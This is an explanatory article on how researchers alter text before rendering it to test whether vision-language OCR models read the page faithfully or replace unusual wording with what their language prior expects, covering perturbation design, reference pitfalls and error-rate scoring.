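# Altering text before it is rendered to test whether multimodal models read or guess

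## Why a correct transcription does not show that a model read the page

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of text into text that a computer can search and edit. Vision-language models (VLMs) now do much of this work. They take images and text as input and generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A VLM given a page with the misprint "prbolem" will often return "problem". *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a weakness that ordinary accuracy scores miss, where the output makes sense but differs from the page. If the word had been printed correctly, the model would still have returned "problem", and nobody could tell from the output whether the word came from the page or from the model's knowledge of English.

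A faithful transcription reproduces the characters shown, even where they make no sense. Repair, which Lee and colleagues call rewriting, replaces them with the original wording or a more plausible one. It draws on the model's language prior, meaning the probabilities the model assigns to different wordings without the evidence of the image. To measure how much a transcription depends on the prior, researchers alter a text, render the altered text as a clean image, and score the output against the altered version. Restoring the expected wording therefore lowers a model's score.

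### How the two kinds of system work

A typical VLM consists of a vision encoder, a language model and a connector between them. The encoder divides the page image into small patches and converts them into a sequence of vectors, the visual tokens. The connector maps these vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model, acting as the decoder, then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the visual tokens, the instruction and whatever it has written so far. It emits one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until it emits a stop signal. The probability of a whole transcription is therefore a product:

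P(text | image) = P(token 1 | image) × P(token 2 | image, token 1) × P(token 3 | image, tokens 1 and 2) × …

Each factor depends on both the image and the preceding words. The decoder was trained on very large amounts of text, so it can predict fairly well how most sentences continue. The output doesn't show which tokens depended more on the image and which depended more on the preceding words.

Traditional recognisers work more locally. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño et al., 2026) describes most of them as a chain of nearly independent stages that analyse the layout, find the text and then recognise it. In Tesseract and Kraken, two widely used examples, a neural network runs along the image of a line and gives each narrow slice a score for every character in a fixed alphabet, plus a blank. A simple rule then merges repeated labels and drops the blanks. *Reading or Guessing?*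 (Karamolegkou, Angleraud et al., 2026), which compares both systems with five VLMs on Ancient Greek and Arabic books, stresses that neither has a decoder that writes each token using the previous ones. The recognition task itself limits how much text they can output and in which alphabet.

Such a recogniser will confuse *e* with *c* on a worn page. It may have learned some letter patterns from its training data, but it has no general language model to turn "prbolem" into "problem". According to *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on reading illegible signs and labels, conventional pipelines that use wider context typically have a separate language model correct the finished output without access to the image.

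### Weighing the image against the expected word

The trade-off between image and expectation has a standard mathematical form, much older than VLMs. Chen (1996), in *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language*, gives the version for OCR as one case of a model that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 for messages on a noisy line. Imagine that someone began with a string of characters, and that printing and scanning turned it into an image. The task is to find the string that most probably gave rise to that image. By Bayes' rule,

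P(string | image) ∝ P(image | string) × P(string)

The first factor on the right is the probability of getting this image from a page that bears the string, which *Estimating Post-OCR Denoising Complexity on Numerical Texts* (2023) calls the noise model. The second factor is the prior. The probability of the image is the same for every candidate string, so it cancels when two candidates are compared. The odds between them are the odds from the image multiplied by the odds from the prior.

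Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that the prior favours "problem" over "prbolem" by a million to one. A sharp image, with the *b* plainly in front of the *o*, might favour "prbolem" by a hundred million to one. Dividing the second figure by the first gives odds of 100 to 1 for "prbolem", so the model transcribes the misprint faithfully. If the page is blurred until the image favours "prbolem" by only ten thousand to one, the odds become 100 to 1 for "problem", and the model corrects the word. The blurred image is still strong evidence for the misprint, but not strong enough to outweigh the prior.

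A model's transcription can depend on its language prior as well as on the image. *LinguDistill* (2026) compares two small VLMs, one of which had extra training to restore its command of language. On fifty images of meaningless text, the model with the stronger language prior failed on eleven and the other on four. One of the failures turned "PEAEC" into "peace". Some of the others were misreadings, such as "eeorGg" shortened to "gg", so the gap doesn't only reflect how often the models changed nonsense into real words.

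The equation describes a VLM only loosely. Chen's systems used a separate model for each factor, whereas a VLM learns the left-hand side directly, without computing the factors separately. Its prior also changes from word to word because it depends on the text already written, which may contain mistakes. Finally, a page counts as sharp only if its detail reaches the decoder. A page that looks clear to a person can still lose detail in the encoder, leaving the decoder with something like the blurred page.

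Chen's thesis also shows why reading text so easily turns into correcting it. Spelling correction uses the same equation as OCR, with an imperfect typist in place of the printer and scanner. OCR should recover the string on the page, including any misprints. But a prior learned from mostly correct text gives misprinted strings almost no probability, so a system using it treats a misprint much like a smudge.

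### What an ordinary benchmark can and cannot separate

On a correctly spelled page, the image and the prior favour the same answer. With the numbers above, a sharp image of "problem" and the prior together favour the right answer by a hundred trillion to one. If the image favours neither string, the prior alone still favours "problem" by a million to one, so the model gives the same output and gets the same mark.

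Lee and colleagues found a difference between two models that did not show up on unaltered pages. Gemini 3 Flash and the small open model Qwen3.5-4B each got 0.35% of words wrong on unaltered English pages. When the researchers scrambled the inner letters of about 7% of the words, Gemini got 0.6% of the scrambled words wrong and Qwen got 3% wrong. Only part of that difference came from the models restoring the original spelling. In an example from *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026), two VLMs (DeepSeek-OCR and Qwen2.5-VL 72B) and a traditional pipeline (PaddleOCR-v5) all transcribed a natural text perfectly. When the text was random strings of letters, the VLMs got hardly any words right, while the traditional pipeline got most of them.

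### When repair is a fault

If a blurred word could be either "problem" or a misprint of it, "problem" is usually the better guess, because misprints are rare. Most people would also write "problem". Correcting a misprint is an error only when the letters are legible and the task calls for a literal copy.

Arithmetic illustrates the second condition. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026), in *DiploMat*, consider a pupil who has written 37 × 9 = 533. Some VLMs transcribe this as 37 × 9 = 333, which is the correct product. That helps someone who wants to know the product, but a teacher marking the work needs to see the 5 because it is the pupil's mistake.

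Archives have the same need. Gardella and colleagues tested OCR on 175 page images from the records of the Uruguayan military dictatorship of 1973–1985, which historians and human rights investigators use to reconstruct what the state did and to whom. The best VLM had a median character error rate (roughly the share of characters wrong) of 1.7%, against 5.7% for the best traditional system. Yet VLMs also replaced the names of people and countries with other names, mostly where the scan was clearly legible, and added names to lists. A swapped name adds only a few character errors but may put the wrong person in the record. The spelling corrections were also inconsistent. Although prompted to preserve the original spelling, one model corrected "avejas" to *abejas* (bees) but left "permamentes" unchanged.

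Lee and colleagues add legal, medical and forensic documents to the list. They tested identifiers directly by having systems find ten-character product codes, such as B0CNSR37BD, in 150 real documents. Pipelines that ran OCR first and passed the text to a language model reached a median F1 score (which counts both missed and false codes) of 93.5%. VLMs that worked straight from the page images reached 68.6%. The comparison favours the pipelines, because they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for extraction, which is far stronger than the small open models that worked from images. Still, the task shows that errors in identifiers are hard to spot, because a code with one wrong character looks as valid as the right one and cannot be checked against a dictionary.

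In other settings, repairing the text is helpful. Context can recover words from a faded scan or a distant shop sign, and for someone searching an archive by keyword, "problem" is more useful than "prbolem". Karamolegkou and colleagues, whose results are mostly unfavourable to VLMs, say that linguistic expectations can improve recognition when they complement the visual evidence rather than replace it.

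### Removing, degrading and altering the input

Researchers have tried several ways of testing whether a model uses an image or guesses what it contains. The simplest is to remove the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four then-leading models the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images, and the models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. A small text-only model they trained on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark outperformed both the radiologists and every multimodal model in the comparison.

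Removing the image thus shows how much of a score requires no image, which depends mainly on the questions. It is less informative about what a model does when the image is there. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares each model's answers with and without the picture, but treats the result only as a proxy, because the answer alone does not show whether the model relied on its prior. The method is even weaker for transcription. A request to copy out a page contains no clues to the page's text, so unless the model has memorised that text, it can only invent something, and its score should fall to almost nothing. That drop would prove that the image contributes something, but the model could still be reading half the letters and guessing the rest.

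Degrading an image tests whether a model can recognise when text is no longer readable. In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) blurred, covered or faded parts of identity cards, receipts and similar documents, and sorted the characters into three classes: legible, partly obscured but still recognisable to a person, and unrecognisable. A model should transcribe the first two and leave a space in place of the third. In their example, the word "Beautiful" has its *e* partly covered and its *t* and *i* completely hidden, so the right answer is "Beau", a gap, and "ful". A model that uses its knowledge of English to fill the gap gets the word right but fails the test. On an identity number, where such knowledge doesn't help, filling the gap produces a false number.

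It is difficult to decide which damaged characters are still visible. He and colleagues used several multimodal models, including GPT and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, to make this judgement, so the reference answers depend partly on the kind of system being tested. Regions with no recoverable text avoid this problem. The Uruguayan archive contains such regions, and most VLMs produced plausible words for them even though the prompt offered a marker for illegible passages. The words differed between models, which suggests that they came from the models' priors.

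Text can be altered without degrading the image, for example by swapping letters within a word or substituting look-alike characters before the page is rendered. The correct transcription is then known exactly, and it differs from what the model would guess from its prior, whereas on an ordinary page the two almost always match. According to Lee and colleagues, a model that guesses on the degraded images of He and colleagues fills in text it cannot see, while one that guesses on altered text overrides evidence it can see.

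Text-only research has studied scrambled words for longer. Grainger and Whitney discussed in 2004 how people read them, Belinkov and Bisk showed in 2018 that such noise makes machine translation worse, and Cao and colleagues found in 2023 that language models can unscramble words about as well as people. Those models received the scrambled characters directly, so the studies could not test whether a model reports what an image shows.

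Liang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-OCR a page with "already" changed to "ayreadl", and the model returned "already". The letters were clear but in the wrong order, and misreading individual shapes is unlikely to put them all back in place. The model's corrections do not always restore the original word. It transcribed "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", as "expected", which fits the sentence but appeared in neither version of the page.

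When a model repairs an altered word that a person could read, its output departs from the page. That alone does not show whether the encoder lost the letters or the decoder later replaced them with more probable ones. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama investigated this by keeping the image fixed and changing the question. All ten open VLMs they tested replaced handwritten digits with the arithmetically correct ones when transcribing a whole equation, even though they reported the same digits correctly when asked for them alone. In those cases at least, the encoder had preserved the digit.

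## How the altered pages are made

To tell whether a model has changed a text, a researcher must know which characters are on the page. In most studies, researchers therefore start from a text file, alter it, and keep the altered text as the reference for scoring. They typeset the altered passage and the original in the same way, so the original can serve as a control. The last step, which is easy to leave out, is to check that a person can read the altered letters in the image.

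### Choosing a text and fixing the reference

The choice of text affects how easily a model can guess the original wording. Lee and colleagues built their benchmark, FaithC4, from C4, a large collection of text from the web. FaithC4 has 1,455 single-page documents: 500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean. Many language models were trained on C4, so the tested models' training data may include some of these passages. Karamolegkou and colleagues used Ancient Greek prose and passages from 35 Arabic books. Liang and colleagues used 112 English pages from Fox, a benchmark that already includes correct transcriptions.

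If a passage fits on one page, the altered text can serve directly as the reference. Longer texts run over several pages, and an alteration can push a word from one page to the next. Karamolegkou and colleagues used Greek texts that filled up to six pages. They typeset them with the program LuaLaTeX and then extracted each page's text from the finished PDF, so the reference for each page contains the words printed on that page.

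Editing a scan would be much harder. Changing one letter would mean pasting in another with matching ink, slant and paper, and any visible trace of the edit would be another difference from the control. For one experiment in *ZeroSense*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did edit existing pages. They took 1,478 page images from DDI-100, a dataset that records each word's position, then cut out whole words and swapped those of similar size. The pages still looked much like the originals. This method can change the order of words but cannot produce the misspellings that most tests of repair need.

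Pages typeset from scratch are somewhat less realistic. Karamolegkou and colleagues note that their rendered pages lack the full range of scan noise and layouts found in historical collections. But the letters are clean, and the same passage can appear in a dozen versions that differ only in the alteration.

### What a faulty reference does to the score

Many PDFs already contain a text layer, an invisible copy of the words that search functions and screen readers use. This layer would be a convenient reference for checking a model's transcription, and the DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?*, a study of tools for producing accessible documents, began by using it. The researchers had Gemini Flash 3.5 convert a 317-page Canadian public inquiry report, then compared the output with the text layer, which they had exported with Acrobat Pro. In 1,404 matched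 blocks of prose containing about 70,000 words, the two versions differed in 3.34% of the words, and these differences seemed to be the model's errors.

Most of the differences came from the text layer. In about 478 cases it kept a hyphen from the end of a printed line, as in "estab-lished". In about 175 cases it stored a capital V, I or X as a lower-case letter, which produced "COvID". In a handful of other places it ran words together or cut them short, turning "hall" into "hal". A second extraction program, MuPDF, returned the same wrong capitals, while the page images showed the correct ones. These cases total about 660, but 3.34% of 70,000 words is more than 2,300, so the published list does not account for every difference. Some of the rest were errors in matching up the paragraphs. The researchers checked the remaining candidates by eye against the printed page and found only four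 places where the model had changed the text. In one, the page has "enable theme to provide" and the model wrote "them".

Four words in 70,000 is about 0.006%. A faulty reference can inflate the error rate and also create false evidence of repair. When the text layer used as the reference has "hal" where the page has "hall", a model that reads the page correctly seems to have corrected the word. If the text layer instead had the correct spelling of a word that the page misspells, a model that repaired the misprint would be scored as correct.

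Extracting the reference from a newly typeset PDF doesn't remove this risk, because the extraction program reads the same kind of text layer. Karamolegkou and colleagues used PyMuPDF, which is built on the program that returned "COvID" from the inquiry report. But anyone who has typeset a page also has the text that went into it, and can compare that text with the extracted version before testing a model.

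### Why the control has to be typeset too

Liang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-OCR on the original Fox page images and on clean pages they had typeset from the same transcriptions. In the model's most compressed mode, precision (roughly, the share of its output that was correct) averaged 83.9% on the original images and 88.0% on the typeset pages. When they then swapped two letters in 5% of the words, precision was 83.7%.

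The swapped letters lowered scores by 4.3 percentage points compared with the matching control, but they seem to have had almost no effect compared with the original images. The new pages were easier to read for reasons unrelated to spelling, which almost exactly offset the drop.

### One sentence through the operations

The table shows what the main operations do to the sentence "The captain described the damaged harbour." Some operations apply to selected words and others to the whole text. The last column is about a person who knows English but has not been told how the sentence was altered.

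| Operation | Result | What it removes | What remains | Can a reader recover the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap neighbouring words | The described captain the damaged harbour. | Word order at one point | Every word, most phrases | Usually |
| Shuffle words in groups of three | described The captain harbour the damaged. | Order within phrases | Every word, in roughly its old place | Usually |
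| Reverse the words | harbour damaged the described captain The. | Normal direction of reading | Every word and its neighbours | Yes |
| Shuffle all the words | damaged The harbour captain the described. | All word order | Every word, the topic | Not with certainty |
| Swap neighbouring letters | The catpain described the damaged harbour. | Letter order at one point | Nearly all of the word's shape, the context | Yes |
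| Scramble the inside of a word | The cpiaatn described the damaged harbour. | Order of the inner letters | First and last letter, the context | Usually |
| Shuffle a whole word | The ntpaiac described the damaged harbour. | All letter order in the word | Its letters, the context | Often |
| Shuffle letters in groups of three | hTe pcaitan sdeicrdbe hte mdagead rhauobr. | Spelling of every word | Letters in roughly their old places | With effort |
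| Reverse the letters of each word | ehT niatpac debircsed eht degamad ruobrah. | Normal spelling throughout | Each letter's neighbours, word order | Yes, once the reader notices |
| Redistribute letters across the sentence | rda ehbtuce aTgdnrieh osa dcpeamt brhiead. | Every word | Word lengths, letter frequencies | No |
| Substitute look-alike letters | The coptaln described the damaged harbour. | Some exact letters | The word's outline, the context | Usually |
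| Substitute random letters | The rgwuxoe described the damaged harbour. | The whole word | Its length, the context | Only by guessing |
| Write random letters throughout | kGuw Tpz orBnyeq XcI mdVauhs wL. | All words and spelling patterns | Spaces between strings | No |
| Substitute absurd words | The captoon teaspooned the damaged harpist. | The sense | Grammar, English-looking spelling | In part |
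| Choose improbable words | Whom gravel Tuesday of enzymes thirteen. | Predictability from context | Real words | No |

The local shuffles (in small groups), the reversals and the full random shuffles come from *Mission*, in which Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested a claim by Noam Chomsky and others that language models learn languages impossible for humans as easily as real ones. They changed the word order of a large body of English text in various ways and trained small GPT-2 models on each version. The models learned the altered languages less well than English. Karamolegkou and colleagues adapted three of these changes for page images, applying them first to the words of a text and then to the characters within words.

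Kallini and colleagues asked whether someone who knew the rule behind each change could undo it. Their local shuffle rearranges every group of words in the same way: "He cleans his" becomes "his He cleans", and "very messy books" becomes "books very messy". A reader who knows the rule can restore the text exactly, and can do the same with reversed text. Their fully random shuffle draws a new order for each sentence, so the data contain no record of the original order.

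This kind of reversibility matters less in a transcription test, because a VLM sees only a page or so of altered text, too little to learn a rule from. It matters more whether the model can find a more plausible wording to replace the printed one. For example, "catpain" is easily read as a misspelling of "captain". A random word order gives the model little to repair because every word is spelled correctly, even though no rule can restore the original order.

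The names of these operations are not standard. Kallini and colleagues use "local shuffle" for shuffling tokens within groups of three, five or ten, while *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) uses it for exchanging each token with its neighbour. Kallini and colleagues also shuffled tokens rather than whole words, so "bookshelf" could end up in three separate pieces. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives similar examples in which "suitcase" is split. Terms also vary in work on page images. Karamolegkou and colleagues use "random" for redistributing the existing letters, Lee and colleagues for replacing the letters of selected words, and Liang and colleagues for writing a whole document of meaningless strings.

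Even simple letter swaps differ between papers. Karamolegkou and colleagues exchange neighbouring letters, whereas Liang and colleagues exchange any two letters in a word, as when "already" became "ayreadl". Lee and colleagues scramble words of five or more letters but keep the first and last letters in place. Some random alterations fail to produce a misspelling. Scrambling the middle letters of "seen" changes nothing, and swapping two letters in "from" can give "form", another real word. A well-designed program would reject such results and try again.

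Liang and colleagues also replaced important words with absurd ones. They turned "published in other issues of the Speaker" into "breadboxed in other whispers of the Squeaker", which mixes invented words like "breadboxed" with real words in the wrong place like "whispers". They meant the replacements to preserve the letter shapes and layout, but the match is only rough. In one example, they replaced "butterfly" with "breadflutter", which is three letters longer.

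Gao and colleagues wanted text with no helpful context at all. Their program goes through a document and, at each position, has a language model compute the probability of every possible next word given the words so far. It then picks only from words whose probability falls below a threshold:

allowed words = { w : P(w | preceding words) < τ }

The chosen words had probabilities between one in a million and one in ten million, and none exceeded one in a hundred thousand. Gao and colleagues prefer choosing improbable words to shuffling because a shuffled page still contains related words. For example, "captain" and "damaged" make "harbour" more likely wherever it appears on the page.

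On these pages, which Gao and colleagues describe as a semantic vacuum, the model's prior still operates and works against the printed text. DeepSeek-OCR, the model they tested, has a vocabulary of 128,827 tokens, according to Karamolegkou and colleagues. A model with no preference among them would give each one a probability of about eight in a million. The words that Gao and colleagues chose are roughly 8 to 80 times less likely than that, so the evidence from the image has to be strong enough to outweigh the model's expectation of other words. The pages may also keep some regularity that helps the model. Gao and colleagues call the inserted units both tokens and words. To the extent that they are whole words, their spelling is normal, and a model that has read "grav" can still guess "gravel".

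### How many words, and how badly damaged

Researchers have to decide how many words to alter and how to alter them. The share perturbed is the proportion of words or characters changed, and the depth of perturbation is how far each altered word is from any real word. "More disruption" can mean an increase in either.

On a page of 600 words, swapping two neighbouring letters in 5% of the words produces 30 slightly misspelled words. Doing the same to 25% produces 150, which raises the share of words altered but not the depth, meaning how much each word is altered. Replacing every letter in the original 30 words increases the depth while keeping the share at 5%.

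Karamolegkou and colleagues vary both the share of words altered and the depth of the alteration. Their swaps and shuffles affect 5%, 10% or 25% of words. Going from 5% to 25% swaps raises the share, while going from 10% swaps to 10% shuffles raises the depth. The local, reversed and random conditions alter the whole text, so moving from a 25% shuffle to full reversal quadruples the share and also changes the type of damage. Their graph of the results sensibly joins only the swap and shuffle points with lines, because the other conditions do not lie further along the same scale. Liang and colleagues went straight from pages with 10% of words shuffled to pages of random letters. This raised share and depth to their maximum at once, so a drop in accuracy between those two conditions cannot be attributed to either alone.

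The two quantities also affect each other. A model can restore "catpain" more easily when one word in twenty is misspelled than when every word is, because it can guess the word from an almost intact sentence.

For spelling changes, a researcher could measure depth as the number of single-letter edits to the nearest dictionary word. This measure would miss words that are spelled correctly but unexpected in context. "Harpist" and "gravel" have a depth of zero, but a model might still replace them because they make no sense in their sentences. The studies mostly just name the operation, so readers have to judge how severe the change is.

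### Making languages comparable

For FaithC4, described in an earlier paper, Lee and colleagues altered English documents from two sources. The scientific papers averaged 1,361 words, of which they changed 167, or about 12%. The software documents averaged 697 words, of which they changed 56, or about 8%. This difference could distort a comparison between the two sources, because a model could lose more points on the scientific papers simply because a larger share of their words had been changed.

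The first version of FaithC4 fixed the selection rate instead. Lee and colleagues altered 8% of eligible words, which had at least four characters and no digits or punctuation. A smaller share of Korean words was eligible, because each written character stands for a whole syllable and many words have fewer than four characters. An English page ended up with about 28 altered words, or 4.7% of the total, while a Korean page had about 10, or 2.2%. Scrambling changed 2.8% of the characters in English but only 1.2% in Korean. A model could therefore look more robust in Korean because the Korean pages were altered less.

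In the current version, Lee and colleagues adjust the number of altered words with the aim of changing about 5% of the characters on every page. An English page has between 25 and 46 altered words, depending on the operation, and a Korean page has between 17 and 31. Chinese has no spaces between words, so they divide the text into blocks of four characters and alter between 25 and 46 of those. They leave out scrambling in Chinese because it moves characters within a word, and Chinese text doesn't mark where words begin and end.

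In the recalibrated benchmark, most models lose more accuracy in Korean than in English, the reverse of the earlier result. Lee and colleagues attribute the change to calibration, but something else must also have contributed, because GPT-5.4-mini's average rise in error on altered English pages fell from 1.9 to 1.5 percentage points between the two versions, even though the English pages now contain more altered characters.

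The program can hold constant the share of characters it changes or the share of words, but not both. Random substitution changes nearly every letter in a word, while scrambling leaves the first and last letters alone and often returns others to their old positions. In the first version, random substitution changed about six letters in each selected English word, and scrambling changed about three and a half. To change the same 5% of characters, the program has to scramble more words than it replaces with random letters. Comparing languages raises a similar problem, because one Korean character carries as much sound as two or more English letters. Changing 5% of the characters may therefore do more damage in Korean, and a different unit of measurement could change the ranking again.

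The replacement characters can also differ in familiarity. Lee and colleagues draw random Chinese replacements from a list of 3,500 common characters, but draw Korean ones from all 11,172 modern syllables that computers can encode. Many of those syllables rarely occur in ordinary text, so a Korean page with random replacements may contain shapes that were rare in a model's training data.

### What typesetting can change by accident

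Arabic letters join to their neighbours, and most have different shapes at the beginning, in the middle and at the end of a word. Moving a letter therefore often changes its shape and the shapes of the letters next to it. Arabic short vowels are marks above or below a letter, which a computer stores as separate characters. If a program shuffled the characters one by one, some marks would land on the wrong letter or on none, and the page would contain malformed writing as well as altered spelling.

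Karamolegkou and colleagues avoided this by moving each letter together with its marks. The letters' shapes still changed, so for every altered passage they recorded the proportion of letters that changed form, how the joined letter groups changed, and how much the text's length changed. None of these measures consistently predicted how much accuracy a system lost, so changes of shape are unlikely to be the main cause, though they could still have a smaller effect.

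English raises milder problems. Reversing "The", for example, puts a capital at the end of a word. Rearranging a word's letters hardly affects its width, but replacing an *i* with an *m* makes it wider. If the word no longer fits on its line, it moves to the next, and later line breaks can shift too. On a full page, the last line may run onto the next page. The typesetting program may also hyphenate an altered word at the end of a line, and the reference then has to treat the hyphen as the control does.

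More complicated layouts add errors unrelated to spelling. Karamolegkou and colleagues restricted their Greek comparison to single-column pages because systems can read two columns in the wrong order. In Arabic they kept only paragraphs available in every condition, which left 133 of 135 for the word-order test but only 90 of 140 for the character test.

Gao and colleagues went furthest in matching layouts, because they wanted to replace all the text on existing pages while keeping the appearance. Their program first finds the blocks of text. If a dataset gives only the positions of scattered words, the program finds the empty vertical strips between columns, then merges neighbouring boxes within each column into paragraphs. Next it estimates the font size by trying different sizes to find the largest at which the original text fits the height of its box and roughly fills the width. It counts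 the words in each box, or the characters if the text is Chinese, and generates the same number of improbable words or characters. Finally it erases the original print, fills the gaps with matching background texture, and sets the new text in the boxes.

The altered page has the columns, type sizes and background noise of the original, but matches it less closely in the number of letters. A box that held forty words receives forty new ones, and rare words tend to be longer than common ones, so the new text may be more crowded. Some of the extra errors on these pages could then come from smaller or denser print instead of the missing context.

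### Whether the letters can be told apart

These methods assume that the image contains enough evidence to identify the altered characters. That assumption is safe for scrambled words in clean print, since the letters are ordinary ones in an unusual order, but less safe for look-alikes. The English substitution list in Lee and colleagues includes *m* to *rn* and *d* to *cl*, and they describe such substitutions as "visually indistinguishable at typical reading sizes". FaithC4 still counts it as rewriting if the page has "problern" and the model returns "problem".

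If the image fits both strings equally well, "problem" is the better answer, as it is for a blurred word. The substitution can even produce another real word, as when "modem" becomes "modern". Most substitutions on the list are much easier to see, including *a* to *o*, *b* to *h* and *s* to *z*. Few people would mistake "stsndord" for "standard" if they looked closely. The look-alike condition therefore mixes clear alterations with some that may be invisible, and a single score does not separate them.

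In the earlier paper by Lee and colleagues, when Tesseract got a look-alike word wrong, it returned the original word about 15% of the time, compared with less than 1% for scrambled words. Since Tesseract has no general language model, it probably mistook some substituted letters for the ones they resembled. Some of the VLMs' apparent repairs of look-alike words may be the same kind of misreading.

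Human readers could settle which substitutions are visible, if researchers ask them the right question. For *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) collected over 30,000 judgements from 150 people. Each person saw two altered versions of a word, without the original, and said which was more legible, or that both or neither were. For the test set, three people judged each pair. All three agreed on 49% of pairs, and at least two agreed on 93%. The number of replaced letters and the closeness of the replacements were poor guides to legibility. A simple statistical model using only these two measures agreed with the researchers' own judgements 57% of the time. Changing only a few letters therefore doesn't guarantee that a benchmark's pages are legible.

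Seth and colleagues call a word legible if a reader can work out the original, but a transcription test needs readers to identify the characters that are actually there. "Problern" is legible by their definition, though readers may be unable to identify its exact letters. Nobody could recover "captain" from the random string "rgwuxoe", but anyone can copy it. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) is a better template for the procedure because it tested people and VLMs on the same images of distorted Chinese characters and overlapping English words, although it also measured recognition of the intended text.

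Researchers could check the altered words by asking people to copy them letter by letter. Since people also correct misprints without noticing, the researchers could show each word alone, or show an image and ask whether it shows "problem" or "problern". If readers chose correctly only about half the time, the researchers could drop that substitution or report it separately. Gao and colleagues did a more limited check, in which people verified for a subset of the pages that rendering had preserved the text.

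The readers should see the image at the size the model receives. FaithC4 uses 9-point type, and Karamolegkou and colleagues shrink any page larger than about one megapixel before giving it to a VLM. If an A4 page of 9-point type were shrunk this way, its small letters would be about six pixels high, and the gap between *r* and *n* would be around a pixel or less. A person who can tell "problern" from "problem" in print might not be able to in that image.

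## How error rates are turned into evidence of repair

Most scores for a transcription start from its edit distance, the smallest number of single-character substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) that separates it from the reference. *Design Considerations in Low-Resource Archival OCR* (2026) gives the usual formula for the character error rate:

CER = (S + D + I) / N

N is the number of characters in the reference. The word error rate (WER) uses the same formula but counts whole words, so a word with one wrong letter adds as much error as a completely different word. Both rates can exceed 100%, because a model can insert any amount of text that is not on the page.

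A researcher might alter the line "the problem was standard" (24 characters, including spaces) to "the prbolem was sdanartd" before rendering it. The table compares three possible outputs with both versions.

| Reader | Output | CER against altered text | WER against altered text | CER against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | the prbolem was sdanartd | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| Repairing | the problem was standard | 20.8% | 50% | 0% |
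| Misreading | the prholcm was sdenorfd | 20.8% | 50% | 33.3% |

The repaired line is five edits from the altered one. Exchanging *o* and *b* counts as two edits, because edit distance has no operation for swapping letters. Turning "standard" into "sdanartd" takes three: changing the first *t* to *d*, deleting the *d* after the *n*, and inserting a *t* before the last letter. Five edits over 24 characters give a CER of 20.8%, and two wrong words out of four give a WER of 50%.

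The third reader misread five letters at random and got the same scores against the altered text. (Its WER depends on where the errors fall, from 25% if all five are in "sdanartd" to 100% if they touch every word.) Only the comparison with the original separates the two outputs. The repaired line matches it exactly, while the misread line is eight edits away.

This comparison is less clear on a full page, because most words are the same in both versions. Researchers therefore also align the output with the reference and check each altered word separately.

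### Sorting the altered words

Lee and colleagues sort the errors on altered words in FaithC4 into four classes. The examples below are possible misreadings of "sdanartd".

| Class | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten | Matches the original word | standard |
| Close | At most two edits from the altered word | sdanarfd |
| Moderate | More than two edits away, but at least half the characters agree | sdenorfd |
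| Wrong | Unrelated to either version | captain |

The first two rules can overlap. "Problem" is the original of "prbolem" and is also only two edits from it, so the program must check for the original first to classify the word correctly.

The rewritten class also misses some cases in which a model followed the context instead of the letters. DeepSeek-OCR read "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", as "expected". That output is four edits from the eight-letter string, so it just qualifies as moderate. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-4B read one highlighted word on each page. Most of its wrong answers were prominent words from elsewhere on the page, such as "innovation" for an altered "Leonardo".

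The percentages are easy to misread because the four classes cover only the altered words that a model got wrong. Qwen3.5-4B got 3% of the scrambled English words wrong and restored the original word in 27% of those cases (its rewritten share), or about 0.8% of all the scrambled words. Lee and colleagues at one point mistakenly describe the 27% as a share of all the altered words.

Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *When VLMs Trust Context*, avoid this problem by labelling every answer as literal, canonical (the conventional spelling) or other. They generated 781 scenes that each contain a misspelled word, such as "ieopard". GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct both gave the conventional spelling 19.46% of the time, so comparing only their repair rates would miss a difference in how faithfully they read. GPT-5.5 copied 78% of the words correctly and Qwen only 62%, because Qwen made many more errors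 of other kinds.

The canonical label describes a model's output, not how the model arrived at it. A model that mistakes the *i* in "ieopard" for an *l* produces the conventional spelling without correcting anything. The models produced the conventional spelling for 60% of the images in which lower-case *l* and *i* were swapped, compared with 37% for other substitutions based on letter shape. Cheng and colleagues say this difference is compatible with both misreading and correction.

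A fall in repair does not necessarily mean more faithful copying either. In *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the GlitchText benchmark, which reports the share of altered items copied as shown and the share restored to the original. When they added guidance from a second model to their training of Qwen3.5-2B, the share restored fell from 4.21% to 3.14%, but the share copied correctly rose only from 91.30% to 91.31%. The share of other errors therefore rose by almost as much as the share restored fell.

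### Repairs that happen by chance

A system with no knowledge of the language will sometimes misread an altered word back into its original. To turn "prbolem" back into "problem", it must read *b* as *o* and then *o* as *b*. If it misreads 2% of letters and picks each wrong letter at random from the other 25, the chance of making both mistakes is (0.02/25)², less than one in a million. Undoing a single look-alike letter or digit takes only one mistake, often a common one, so it is much more likely to happen by chance.

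Kawakatsu and Ishiyama, who tested whether models replace wrong digits in handwritten equations with the arithmetically correct ones, estimate how many repairs each model's ordinary misreadings would produce. From a set of comparison images, such as correct equations, they work out how often the model reads each written digit *w* as each digit *v*, which they call C[w, v]. When the model misreads a false equation, the probability that it lands exactly on the true one is

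q = ∏ C[wᵢ, tᵢ] / (1 − ∏ C[wᵢ, wᵢ])

Here wᵢ is the digit written in position *i* and tᵢ is the digit in the same position of the true equation. The numerator is the probability of misreading the one changed digit as the true digit and reading all the others as written. The denominator is the probability of misreading at least one digit.

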